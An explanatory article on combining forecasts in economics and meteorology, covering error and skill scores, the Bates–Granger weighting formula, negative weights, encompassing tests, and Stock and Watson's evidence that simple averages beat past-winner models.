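# Combining forecasts in economics and weather prediction

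## How forecasts are scored and what it means to combine them

Forecast combination, or pooling, means making one forecast out of several, usually by taking a weighted average. The alternative is selection, or picking, which means using only the model judged best, usually on its past record. Economists forecasting inflation and meteorologists forecasting storms both face this choice because they usually have several models whose forecasts usually differ.

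Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, traced the idea of pooling back to Laplace, who derived a formula in 1818 for combining two estimates of the same quantity but concluded that nobody could use it without knowing how the errors were distributed. At an ox-weight-judging competition in 1906, Francis Galton noticed that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the animal's real weight. The modern literature begins with a 1969 article by Bates and Granger. Twenty years later, Clemen judged the findings "virtually unanimous" in favour of pooling. After fifty years of research, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, reached much the same conclusion, but added that pooling improves forecasts only on average.

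Forecasters faced this choice with Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. The National Hurricane Center, the US agency that issues the official Atlantic forecasts, recorded a large disagreement among its models about the storm's path. One of them was the GFS, the American global weather model and normally one of the Center's main guides. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that the GFS kept predicting Melissa would turn out to sea, and that its five-day forecasts missed by about 500 miles on average. Anyone who had picked the GFS would have done very badly, but it was hard to know in advance that it should be dropped.

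Clemen reports that when Newbold and Granger presented evidence for combining forecasts in 1974, several statisticians objected that if adding a second forecast improves the first, the first model was wrong and should be fixed instead. Wang and colleagues answer that economic data rarely come from a process simple enough for any one model to capture, so the search for the true model may never end. Both positions seem reasonable up to a point, and deciding between them in a given case requires measuring how wrong the forecasts were.

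### Error, bias and skill

A forecast error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a model forecasts temperature on three days and comes out too high each time, by 1, 2 and 3 degrees. Its bias is the average error, 2 degrees. Its error variance is the average squared distance of the errors from that bias, here 0.67. The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors themselves, (1 + 4 + 9)/3 = 4.67, and the three quantities always fit together:

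$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{error variance}$$

The square root of the mean squared error, here 2.16, is in degrees. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so one miss of 4 degrees adds as much to the total as sixteen misses of 1 degree. The mean absolute error avoids this by ignoring the signs of the misses and averaging them without squaring.

The split into bias and variance matters because a forecaster can subtract a stable bias, while scatter is harder to remove. But a bias measured in one season may not be stable. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives an average error of 162 nautical miles for the National Hurricane Center's five-day track forecasts in the 2025 Atlantic season. Averaging the misses as vectors, so that opposite misses cancel, leaves a bias of 120 nautical miles to the east-northeast. For the previous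 five seasons, the same calculation leaves only 11 nautical miles, out of a mean error of 185. The 2025 figure rests on 64 forecasts from a few storms, and a correction based on the earlier years would have removed almost none of the 2025 bias.

An error of 162 nautical miles is also hard to judge alone. Some storms are easy. Forecasters therefore compare the error with that of a simple baseline and call the percentage improvement skill:

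$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{\text{baseline error} - \text{forecast error}}{\text{baseline error}}$$

The baseline for hurricane tracks is CLIPER5, a statistical model that extrapolates from the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms, without information about the current state of the atmosphere. In 2025, official 48-hour forecasts missed by 53.4 nautical miles and CLIPER5 by 190.6, a skill of 72%. The official error at 12 hours was much smaller, 20.1 nautical miles, but the skill was only 52% because even the baseline does fairly well that soon.

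Models have to be compared on the same cases. Otherwise, a model that was missing on days that were hard to forecast would look better than it was. The official 48-hour error is 53.4 nautical miles over 148 forecasts, but 49.2 over the 135 for which all the compared models were available.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, showed that measured skill can be biased downward. When two forecasting systems are equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors, and one serves as the baseline for the other, the true skill is zero. But the skill measured in squared errors from $N$ forecasts averages $-2/(N-2)$, which is minus 25% for ten forecasts and minus 2% for a hundred. This happens because the baseline's errors are sometimes very small by chance, and the formula divides by the baseline's score. Wheatcroft prefers to report the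 difference between the two scores. The bias is small over a whole season of forecasts, but it may not be for a single storm or recession.

### Scoring a whole distribution

All of this concerns point forecasts, which give a single number. A density forecast gives a probability distribution, such as the probabilities that inflation will be near 1%, near 2%, and so on. Users often need this fuller forecast. Wheatcroft's example is the Old Faithful geyser, where the wait between eruptions tends to be either short or long. The mean wait lies in between and seldom occurs, so a point forecast of the mean doesn't show that there are two typical waits.

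A score for probability forecasts compares a distribution with the single outcome that occurred. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters can never expect to do better than by stating their honest beliefs. Rewarding forecasters with the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred fails this test. Someone who believes that the chance of rain is 60% would expect a reward of 0.52 for saying so (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but 0.6 for claiming that rain is certain. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews many proper scores, two of which are used in most of the cases that follow.

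The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so it doesn't depend on how the forecast spread the remaining probability over other outcomes. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who gave the outcome zero probability receives an infinite penalty.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, takes account of how far forecasts fall from the outcome. For a set of forecasts, it is their average distance from the outcome minus half the average distance between the forecasts themselves. The second average covers all ordered pairs, including each forecast paired with itself. Lower scores are better. Because of the subtraction, a forecaster who reports real uncertainty is not penalized in full for every possibility that did not occur.

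Suppose a forecaster gives equal probability to inflation of 1, 2 and 6%, and inflation turns out to be 2%. The logarithmic score is −ln(1/3), or 1.10. For the CRPS, the three values lie 1, 0 and 4 points from the outcome, an average of 1.67. Subtracting half the average distance between the values, 1.11, gives a CRPS of 0.56. If the 6 were a 3, the logarithmic score would still be 1.10, since the outcome would still have a probability of one third, but the CRPS would fall to 0.22, because one of the wrong values would be closer to the outcome.

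*A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (2025), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), explains that the CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error. One can therefore compare point and density forecasts directly. Someone who had averaged 1%, 2% and 6% and announced 3% would have scored 1, worse than the 0.56 for keeping all three values as possible outcomes.

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues that evaluators should always report the logarithmic score, because the CRPS favours outcomes near the middle of the forecast distribution even if the forecaster gave them hardly any probability. For example, a forecast that the wait at Old Faithful will be either short or long would get its best CRPS if the wait were medium. But the logarithmic score's infinite penalty for one overconfident forecast can outweigh years of good ones. Waghmare and Ziegel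 point out that two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasts differently, however much data one collects. The choice of score now also affects how people build models. At ECMWF, Dueben, Hahner and colleagues (2024) trained a machine-learning weather model to minimise a version of the CRPS.

### What averaging guarantees

The earlier forecasts of 1, 2 and 6 can also be treated as point forecasts from three different models, with an outcome of 2. Their simple average, which gives every forecast the same weight, is 3, and its squared error is 1. The models' squared errors are 1, 0 and 16, which average 5.67. The average forecast's squared error is much lower than the models' average squared error, and this is not a coincidence of the numbers chosen.

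Write $f_i$ for the forecasts, $\bar f$ for their simple average and $y$ for the outcome. Each model's error has two parts, the error of the average and the model's own distance from the average:

$$f_i - y = (\bar f - y) + (f_i - \bar f)$$

Square both sides and take the mean over the $N$ models. The cross term disappears, because distances from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging gives

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - \bar f)^2$$

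The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the models' forecasts minus their average squared distance from the average forecast. In the example, the distances are −2, −1 and 3, and the mean of their squares is 4.67, so the squared error of the average forecast is 5.67 − 4.67 = 1.

Krogh and Vedelsby derived this for committees of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), and it also holds for unequal weights, so long as they are positive and sum to one. The social scientist Scott Page calls it the Diversity Prediction Theorem. Since the last term can't be negative, the average never does worse than the models do on average. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) puts it this way: one should expect to do better with the average than with an answer picked at random. This conclusion is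 weaker than the theorem, but it also holds for absolute errors, and for the logarithmic score if one averages the probabilities.

More disagreement improves the combined forecast only if it increases by more than the models' average squared error does. If the third model had forecast 10 instead of 6, disagreement would rise from 4.67 to 16.22, but the squared error of the average would also rise, from 1 to 5.44, because the third model would be so much less accurate.

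Under the formula, averaging also helps little when all the models miss on the same side. If the forecasts are 4, 5 and 6 and the outcome is 2, the average forecast has a squared error of 9, while the individual forecasts' squared errors average 9.67. Wang and colleagues note that forecasters want models that fall on opposite sides of the truth but seldom get them, because models tend to share data and methods. This problem is called error correlation, the degree to which two forecasts tend to miss in the same direction at the same time.

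The average can also be less accurate than the best model. In the first example, a forecaster who picked the second model would have beaten the average, because that model was exactly right. Picking the first model would have tied with the average, and picking the third would have given a squared error of 16. Picking one model is better than averaging if the forecaster can tell in advance which models are more accurate, and can do so well enough to make up for the disagreement term, which averaging subtracts from the error without that knowledge.

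The best model on one day may not be the best over a longer period, though. Suppose model A is 3 degrees too high on Monday and exactly right on Tuesday, while model B is exactly right on Monday and 3 degrees too low on Tuesday. Each has a mean squared error of 4.5. The average of the two misses by 1.5 degrees on both days, for a mean squared error of 2.25. It is less accurate than one of the models each day but more accurate than either over the two days. If model B had been right on both days, it would have been more accurate than the average. Bates and Granger's 1969 formula for the weights uses this kind of information about how errors vary and coincide.

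### Two meanings of "ensemble"

Economists mostly use the term "combination" and meteorologists "ensemble", which has two rather different meanings. In both senses, each forecast in the set is called a member.

A single-model ensemble consists of many runs of one model from slightly different starting conditions. Weather centres use these ensembles because nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and small differences at the start grow into large ones. ECMWF produces 51 forecasts, according to its *Fact sheet*: a control run from the best available data, and 50 others with slight changes to the starting conditions and to the model. Forecasters have more confidence in the result when the forecasts stay close together. If they scatter, the weather is hard to predict that day, according to the Met Office's *What is an ensemble forecast?*

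A multi-model ensemble combines forecasts from models that different people built in different ways. The National Hurricane Center uses both multi-model ensembles and ensembles from a single system, sometimes in the same table. TVCA, one of its consensus models, averages the tracks from several models. GDMI is the mean of an ensemble from one system, Google DeepMind's.

The averaging formula applies both to repeated runs of one model and to models with different designs, but the forecasts disagree for different reasons. Fifty runs of one model show how uncertainty about the starting conditions affects the forecast. They do not account for the possibility that the model handles clouds or ocean heat badly, except where its builders have varied those parts. Any fault shared by all fifty runs remains in their average. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that even a million identical networks contain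 no more information than one. Models with different designs may have different faults, so their errors have some chance of cancelling, though they may also be worse models.

### Testing on new data

In hindsight, a forecaster can always find weights that would have done well. If the forecasts were 1, 2 and 6 and the outcome was 2, putting all the weight on the second model gives zero error. The same thing happens less obviously with fitted weights, which are estimated from past errors. Weights chosen to minimize squared error over the past twenty years cannot do worse than a simple average over those years, because equal weights were among the candidates. This in-sample comparison is no evidence that the weights will work next year. Picking the model with the best past record has the same defect, because some model must come first, even if only by luck.

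An out-of-sample test uses outcomes that were not used in the fitting. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* treats this as the only way to determine a forecasting method's accuracy. For data that arrive in order, the usual procedure is to pick a past date, estimate everything from the data up to that date, forecast the next period, record the error, then move forward one period and repeat.

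A fair comparison of forecasts uses only information that was available when they were made. The National Hurricane Center issues a forecast at 15:00 UTC, but the GFS run that starts from the 12:00 observations isn't ready until about 16:00. Scoring that run against the official forecast would be unfair to the forecasters, who never saw it. Cangialosi and colleagues score the previous run, shifted to match the storm's observed position at 12:00. For seasonal comparisons, they also use a version of the baseline, CLIPER5, that starts from what forecasters knew at the time, because its errors are substantially smaller when it starts from the storm positions that analysts settle on after the event.

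## Bates and Granger's airline forecasts and the formula for combining

*Combining Forecasts – Twenty Years Later* (Granger, 1989) traces the idea of the 1969 article to Barnard's 1963 comparison of two sets of forecasts of how many miles the world's airline passengers would fly each month. One set came from exponential smoothing, which moves each new forecast part of the way towards the latest outcome, so that older months gradually lose their influence. The other came from the Box–Jenkins method, then new, which fits a statistical model to a series' own past values and past errors. Box–Jenkins was more accurate, but a simple average of the two did better than either. This raised the question of whether unequal weights would do better still.

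*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the forecast errors for 1953 from the 1969 article. The mean squared error was 196 for exponential smoothing, 188 for Box–Jenkins and 150 for their simple average, a fifth less than for the better method alone. In five of the twelve months, one method was too high and the other too low. In July, for example, exponential smoothing was 24 units too high and Box–Jenkins 10 too low, so the average was only 7 too high. In November, though, both methods were 12 too high, so their average was too.

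Bates and Granger (1969) wrote in *The Combination of Forecasts* that most statisticians and businessmen who have two forecasts try to find the better one and discard the other. They thought this might make sense for someone whose main aim is analysis, but not for someone who wants the best forecast, because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information. It may use variables that the other forecast leaves out, or assume a different relationship between the variables. They warned that assuming a different relationship does not necessarily make the combination more accurate than the better forecast.

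### The variance of a combination

Bates and Granger's formula gives the weights that minimize the expected squared error of the combined forecast. It assumes that both forecasts are unbiased, that the forecaster knows the variance of each forecast's errors and the correlation between them, and that these quantities will stay the same.

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors of the two forecasts, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ their variances, and $\rho$ the error correlation. Give the first forecast a weight of $w$ and the second $1-w$. Because the weights sum to one, the error of the combination is the same weighted average of the two errors:

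$$w f_1 + (1-w) f_2 - y = w e_1 + (1-w) e_2$$

The combination is therefore unbiased too. Squaring the right-hand side and taking the expected value gives its variance:

$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

The last term is where the error correlation enters. To find the best weight, set the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero:

$$2w\sigma_1^2 - 2(1-w)\sigma_2^2 + 2(1-2w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2 = 0$$

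Solving for $w$ gives

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors. It is positive unless the forecasts always make identical errors, so the solution is a minimum. Putting $w^*$ back into $V(w)$ gives the smallest variance that any weights can achieve:

$$V(w^*) = \frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

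This can't exceed the variance of the better forecast, because giving that forecast all the weight was one of the options.

Suppose the errors have standard deviations of 2 and 3 and a correlation of 0.25. Their variances are then 4 and 9, and the product $\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$ is 1.5. The better forecast gets a weight of (9 − 1.5)/(4 + 9 − 3) = 0.75, and the combined forecast has an error variance of 3.375, compared with 4 for the better forecast alone. With equal weights the variance is (4 + 9 + 3)/4 = 4, the same as for the better forecast alone. The table shows the results for the same two forecasts at other correlations.

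| Error correlation | Weight on better forecast | Weight on worse forecast | Variance, best weights | Variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 2.77 | 3.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.375 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 3.86 | 4.75 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | −0.64 | 3.11 | 5.95 |

For these two forecasts, the simple average beats the better one only if their errors have a correlation below 0.25. For any two forecasts with uncorrelated errors, the simple average beats the better one as long as the worse one's error variance is less than three times as large.

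With no correlation, the formula also becomes much simpler, because each forecast's weight is proportional to one divided by its error variance. *Forecast Combination*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin, calls this the Bates–Granger combination and recommends it even for correlated forecasts. In the example, ignoring the correlation changes the weights to 0.69 and 0.31 and raises the variance only slightly, from 3.375 to 3.41. The slides apply the rule to twelve models of US output growth whose root mean squared errors range only from 2.32 to 2.46. Every model gets a weight of 0.08 or 0.09, so the result is practically a simple average.

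In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the variances and the correlation from past errors. Bates and Granger examined several ways of doing so. Clements (2017) explains in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting* that some of these let the weights change over time, because Bates and Granger knew that one forecasting method might not keep its advantage over the other.

The 1953 errors show why this was a reasonable worry. Applied to the whole year, the formula gives Box–Jenkins a weight of 0.525, and the combined forecast has a mean squared error of 149.9, compared with 150.0 for the simple average. Weights calculated in June from the first six months would have been 1.26 for exponential smoothing and −0.26 for Box–Jenkins, because exponential smoothing had been more accurate until then and the errors were highly correlated. Box–Jenkins became much more accurate in the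 second half of the year, and those weights would have produced a mean squared error of 349, compared with 94 for the simple average and 86 for Box–Jenkins alone. Six months is too short a record to judge the formula by, but the assumption of stable and known variances clearly matters.

Much of this theory existed before 1969. Clemen gives Reid, who worked on forecasts of gross national product, joint credit with Bates and Granger for the first general model of how to combine forecasts optimally. Harry Markowitz had used the same algebra in 1952 to choose a portfolio of shares with the smallest variance of returns. A share that moves differently from the rest of a portfolio reduces the portfolio's risk, just as a forecast with different errors improves a combination. Investors also care about the average return, but unbiased forecasts all have an average error of zero, so only the variance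 of the combined error matters.

*On the evolution of the forecast combinations and the pooling ideas* (Sung, 2015) suggests that Granger may have learned the method from Markowitz. The evidence for this seems weak, because anyone who minimizes the variance of a weighted sum gets the same formula, and Granger always named Barnard's article as the source.

### Why a forecast can have a negative weight

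In the table, the worse forecast becomes useless when the correlation reaches 2/3, the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. Above 2/3 it is useful again, but its weight is negative, so the forecaster subtracts part of it.

As an extreme case, suppose the second forecast always misses in the same direction as the first, but by one and a half times as much. If the outcome is 20 and the first forecast is 22, the second must be 23. Someone who knows this pattern can see that the second forecast is higher than the first, conclude that both are too high, and work out by how much. The second forecast is therefore useful for correcting the first, even though it is always worse. The formula gives weights of 3 and −2, and 3 × 22 − 2 × 23 is exactly 20.

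With a correlation of 0.9 the pattern is looser, and the best combination moves away from the worse forecast by a smaller amount:

$$f_1 + 0.64\,(f_1 - f_2)$$

These weights lower the variance from 4 to 3.11. But if the correlation were really 0.6, the same weights would raise it to 6.86, and a forecaster who had overestimated the correlation would have done better to use the first forecast alone. Large positive and negative weights magnify any error in the estimates used to calculate them, which is a practical reason to be suspicious of negative weights, although they are valid in theory.

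### How much more forecasts can help

Suppose now that there are $n$ unbiased forecasts, all equally accurate, with an error variance of $s^2$ and the same correlation $r$ between every pair. No forecast deserves more weight than another, so the simple average is the best combination. Squaring its error gives $n$ terms with an expected value of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ cross terms with an expected value of $rs^2$, all divided by $n^2$:

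$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first does not change, so errors that the forecasts share prevent the variance from falling below $rs^2$. If the errors are uncorrelated, the average of ten forecasts has a tenth of the variance of a single forecast. If the correlation is 0.5, the average of ten has 55% of the variance of a single forecast, and the average of a hundred has 50.5%.

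Going from one forecast to two removes half the variance that averaging can remove, whatever the correlation. This fits a 1978 study by Libby and Blashfield, cited by Clemen, in which most of the improvement came from the first two or three forecasts.

The two airline methods were almost equally accurate in 1953, and the correlation between their errors, measured without subtracting their averages, was about 0.56. According to the formula, adding an unlimited number of equally accurate and equally correlated methods would have reduced the mean squared error from 150 to only 108.

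Liu and Vasnev get to 103 without adding another forecast. They noticed that the average was too high in every month from June to December, so one month's error helped predict the next. They correct the average by half of its error in the previous month. If it was 10 too high in one month, they lower the next forecast by 5. This improved the 1953 forecasts more than combining them had. The example relies partly on hindsight, since one half is close to the correlation between successive errors in the same data. But Liu and Vasnev found that a factor of about one half also often improved the average forecast in a long-running survey of US professional forecasters, although the benefit largely disappeared for forecasts a year ahead. A forecaster may therefore be able to predict some of the error that remains after averaging.

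When the forecasts differ in accuracy or correlation, the general solution, in matrix notation, is

$$\mathbf{w}^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\iota}}{\boldsymbol{\iota}'\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\iota}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the table of error variances and covariances, $\boldsymbol{\iota}$ is a column of ones, and the denominator makes the weights sum to one. The formula gives the same weights as before for two forecasts. Combining ten forecasts requires estimates of 10 variances and 45 covariances, and estimating these from a short record can reduce accuracy more than the better weights improve it.

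### Weights from a regression

In 1984, Granger and Ramanathan showed that forecasters could get the estimated weights from an ordinary regression. Rearranging the combination gives

$$y - f_2 = w(f_1 - f_2) + u$$

where $u$ is the part of the outcome that the combination misses. The regression asks how far the outcome usually lies along the way from the second forecast to the first. If the second forecast is 10, the first is 14 and the outcome is 13, the outcome lies three quarters of the way along. Least squares chooses the single value of $w$ that leaves the smallest sum of squared misses over the whole record. This is the weight that the 1969 formula gives when the forecaster fills in the average squares and products of past errors.

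Granger and Ramanathan then dropped the restrictions. Their general version lets the weights sum to something other than one and adds an intercept, $a$:

$$y = a + b_1 f_1 + b_2 f_2 + u$$

The intercept corrects a stable bias. If both forecasts are always 2 points too high, any weights that sum to one leave the combination 2 points too high, and an intercept of −2 removes the error. The free weights correct errors of scale. Someone who forecasts growth of 4% whenever it turns out to be 2%, and −4% whenever it turns out to be −2%, has an average error of zero if the two outcomes are equally common, so an intercept would not help. A weight of 0.5 would make the forecasts exactly right.

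Clemen notes that Crane and Crotty combined forecasts by regression in 1967, and that other researchers soon contested the unrestricted version, which has more parameters to estimate.

The intercept also makes it harder to tell how much combining the forecasts has helped. Hendry and Clements (2002) show in *Pooling of Forecasts* that when the weights sum to one, a regression with an intercept gives the same result as correcting each forecast for its average error and then combining them. They argue that one should therefore compare the combination with the corrected forecasts, whereas researchers usually compare it with the uncorrected ones.

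This matters in another example from the 1969 article, which Clements reworks, where the forecasts are of an index of output in the gas, electricity and water sector. One model extrapolated a straight line and the other a constant rate of growth, each estimated only from the years before the forecast. From 1950 to 1965, the squared errors added up to 263.3 for the straight line and 84.4 for constant growth. Although the straight line was much worse, combining the forecasts with a weight of 0.16 on it gave a total of 78.8, lower than either model alone. A simple average would have given about 110.

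The improvement came mainly from opposite biases. The constant-growth forecasts tended to be too high, and the straight-line forecasts were far too low after 1960. Clements also reports that when each forecast is corrected by its average error up to that year, the constant-growth model alone has a total of 77.0, lower than that of the original combination. Adding the corrected straight-line forecast with any positive weight makes the result worse.

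The best weight on it is now −0.22, which lowers the total to 72.6. Most of the errors that used to cancel have gone. The weight is negative, as in the earlier example, because the remaining errors have a correlation of about 0.75, which exceeds the ratio of the typical errors, about 0.6. The bias corrections used only errors that a forecaster would have known at the time, while the weights of 0.16 and −0.22 were calculated from all sixteen years. Even with that advantage, the original combination was less accurate than a single corrected model.

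### Combining forecasts or building a better model

This result gives some support to the statisticians who objected in 1974 that an improvement from combining shows a fault in the original model. Clemen's more general version of the objection is that if several models contain useful information, it should in principle be possible to build one model that uses all of it. Hendry and Clements agree for a world in which the relationships between variables never change, because the best forecast there is the expected outcome given all the available information, and no combination can beat it.

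Practitioners at the 1974 discussion were more sympathetic to pooling. Sung quotes Craddock of the Meteorological Office, who had no doubt that combining several predictions based on different physical principles gave better long-range weather forecasts, on average, than any single method.

Granger returned to the problem in 1989, and Wallis (2011) sets out the argument in *Combining forecasts – forty years later*. When two forecasts use the same information, combining them can help only if both use it imperfectly, so the objectors are partly right. But forecasters often have different information. Each may then make the best possible forecast from what they know, and a combination can still improve on all of them, even if no model is faulty.

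As Granger wrote, "aggregating forecasts is not the same as aggregating information sets." Combining the information is better. Suppose two forecasters share information that points to inflation of 2%. The first also has private information that adds 1 point, and the second has unrelated private information that adds 0.6. They forecast 3% and 2.6%, which average 2.8%. Someone with all of this information would forecast 2 + 1 + 0.6 = 3.6%. The average includes the full effect of the shared information but only half the effect of each private piece. With ten forecasters, it would include only a tenth.

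One can correct this with a forecast based only on what everybody knows. With $n$ forecasters, the corrected forecast is $n$ times their average minus $n-1$ times the shared forecast. In the example this gives 2 × 2.8 − 2 = 3.6. The shared forecast has a negative weight because adding the two forecasters' forecasts counts the shared information twice.

The remedy assumes that the forecasters' private information is unrelated, and it is often hard to tell which information they all share. But even a rough correction may help. Wallis describes a 2010 study by Crowe of the average published growth forecasts for 38 countries. Crowe used the latest revision to each average to estimate how much it overweighted shared information. A correction estimated on data up to 2006 would have lowered the root mean squared error of the forecasts for 2007 and 2008 by about 5%.

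Merging the information directly would avoid this problem, but a company or central bank that collects outside forecasts often sees only the numbers, as Sung points out. It then has to combine the forecasts or pick one.

The combination weights can help show whether a model needs improvement. One forecast encompasses another if the best weight on the other is zero, meaning the other adds nothing. In the example with standard deviations of 2 and 3, the better forecast encompasses the worse one only at a correlation of exactly 2/3. At a correlation of 0.25, it does not, because the best weight on the worse forecast is 0.25. A model can therefore be more accurate than a rival without using all the information in the rival's forecast.

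Researchers test for encompassing by running the regression and checking whether the weight on the rival forecast differs from zero by more than chance would explain. In the 1970s, Nelson and Cooper used this kind of comparison on large economic models. According to Clemen, they found that adding a forecast from a simple time-series model significantly reduced the errors of certain economic models. The models' builders could treat such a result as a reason to combine forecasts or to look for what their models had missed.

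Hendry and Clements accept that a forecast encompassed by another should be dropped if the relationships in the economy are stable, particularly from a simple average, which would give the redundant forecast as much weight as the others. They reject this as a general rule because economies sometimes change abruptly, and a model that added nothing before the change may be the most accurate one afterwards.

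## Combining compared with picking the past winner: output growth in seven countries

A forecaster can safely keep only the model with the best past record if good records last. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson tested this on data from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US for 1959 to 1999. They mainly examined predictors one at a time in *Forecasting Output and Inflation* (2003), and compared ways of combining the resulting forecasts in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (2004).

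For each country they collected up to 43 series, including interest rates, share prices, exchange rates, wages, unemployment and the money supply. They used some series in more than one form, such as a level and a change, and the 2004 article has up to 73 predictors per country. Each predictor had its own small model, which forecast output growth over the next two, four or eight quarters from recent growth and recent values of that predictor (Weigt and Wilfling, 2018, *An approach to increasing forecast-combination accuracy through VAR error modeling*). Output was measured as either real GDP or industrial production.

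The benchmark was an autoregression, which forecasts growth from its own past values alone. A one-predictor model adds one other variable. Stock and Watson divided each model's mean squared error by the benchmark's, so a relative error of 0.8 means a mean squared error 20% lower than the benchmark's, and one above 1 means the forecaster would have done better without the predictor. The tests were out of sample, but they used revised GDP figures that forecasters at the time would not have had.

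### How past winners did later

At the end of 1984, the model with the best record since 1971 of forecasting US GDP growth four quarters ahead used the term spread, the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates. The model made economic sense, because when a central bank tightens policy, short-term rates rise relative to long-term ones and the economy usually slows. But over the next fifteen years, its mean squared error was two and a half times the benchmark's. The three runners-up, which used growth in inflation-adjusted measures of the money supply, also did badly.

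| Forecast of US GDP growth | Relative error, 1971–84 | Relative error, 1985–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Term spread | 0.48 | 2.51 |
| Real M2 growth | 0.57 | 1.41 |
| Real M1 growth | 0.62 | 3.51 |
| Real M0 growth | 0.65 | 2.81 |
| Trimmed mean of all forecasts | 0.82 | 1.01 |

The trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts, was less accurate than the four winners in the first period but much more accurate than any of them in the second. However, it no longer beat the benchmark in the second period. US growth had become steadier, and the benchmark's root mean squared error had fallen from 3.19 percentage points to 1.31, which left less room for other predictors to improve on it.

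The US results were fairly typical. Across the seven countries and both measures of output, Stock and Watson had 541 pairs of results for forecasts four quarters ahead. Of the models, 33% beat the benchmark in the first period, 36% in the second, and 13% in both. If success in the two periods had been unrelated, 12% would be expected to succeed in both. About 39% of the models that beat the benchmark in the first period did so again in the second, compared with 34% of those that had not. A model's past success was therefore very little help in predicting whether it would succeed later. Among models with predictors based on asset prices, those that had done especially well tended to do slightly worse later, with a correlation of −0.21 between the logarithms of the relative errors in the two periods.

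Relative errors can change by chance even if the economy doesn't. To see how much, Stock and Watson simulated data from models whose relationships never changed, repeated the exercise, and calculated how far each model's relative error moved between the two periods. The middle 80% of these changes spanned a range of 0.27 in the simulations and 1.00 in the real data, which covered inflation as well as output. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, and many of the relationships probably did change.

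Statistical significance was no better as a guide. Economists often judge a predictor with a Granger causality test, which checks whether adding it improves the fit over the whole sample by more than chance would explain. The predictor passed in 44% of the output equations, but only 12% of the models beat the benchmark in both periods when forecasting two quarters ahead. Passing the test did not make success in both periods more likely. A relationship that was strong for fifteen years and then disappeared can still look significant over forty years of data.

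In their 2004 article, Stock and Watson found that the most successful combinations, such as the simple average, were those that reacted least to the models' recent performance. This is some reason to doubt that it would help a forecaster to switch every year or two to whichever model had done best lately, rather than wait fourteen years before choosing again.

### Averaging unstable forecasts

The trimmed mean of all the forecasts in the 2003 article beat the benchmark in 74 of 81 comparisons across countries, periods, horizons and the two measures of output, even though the individual models were on average less accurate than the benchmark. Its gains were often modest, but in the worst case its error was only 1.04 times the benchmark's.

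The 2004 article tested five kinds of combination. The first was simple rules such as the average. The second gave more weight to models with smaller past errors, with recent errors counting most. Shrinkage methods estimated weights by regression and then pulled them towards equality, while factor methods first summarised the forecasts by a few shared movements. The last kind also used regression weights but let them drift over time. The table shows relative errors for forecasts of GDP growth two quarters ahead from 1981 to 1998, which Weigt and Wilfling reprint for six countries. France is missing because its GDP series was too short.

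| Country | Simple average | Slowly drifting weights | Quickly drifting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Germany | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Italy | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Japan | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| UK | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| US | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

The simple average beat the benchmark in all seven countries, though only by 1% in Italy and Japan. Slowly drifting weights did much better than the simple average in those two countries and slightly worse in the UK and the US. Over all 39 combinations of country, output measure and horizon, slowly drifting weights ranked ahead of the simple average, while quickly drifting weights ranked behind it. This is a qualified success for fitted weights, which often do worse than equal ones.

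Averaging could remove only a limited part of the error because many of the models were nearly copies of each other. They all contained recent growth, and many of their predictors moved together. Weigt and Wilfling started with 63 models of US GDP growth two quarters ahead and dropped one of every pair whose errors had a correlation above 0.85, which left 8. In the UK, the same procedure reduced 31 models to 3. The formula for equally correlated forecasts implies that averaging sixty such models may reduce error little more than averaging a handful.

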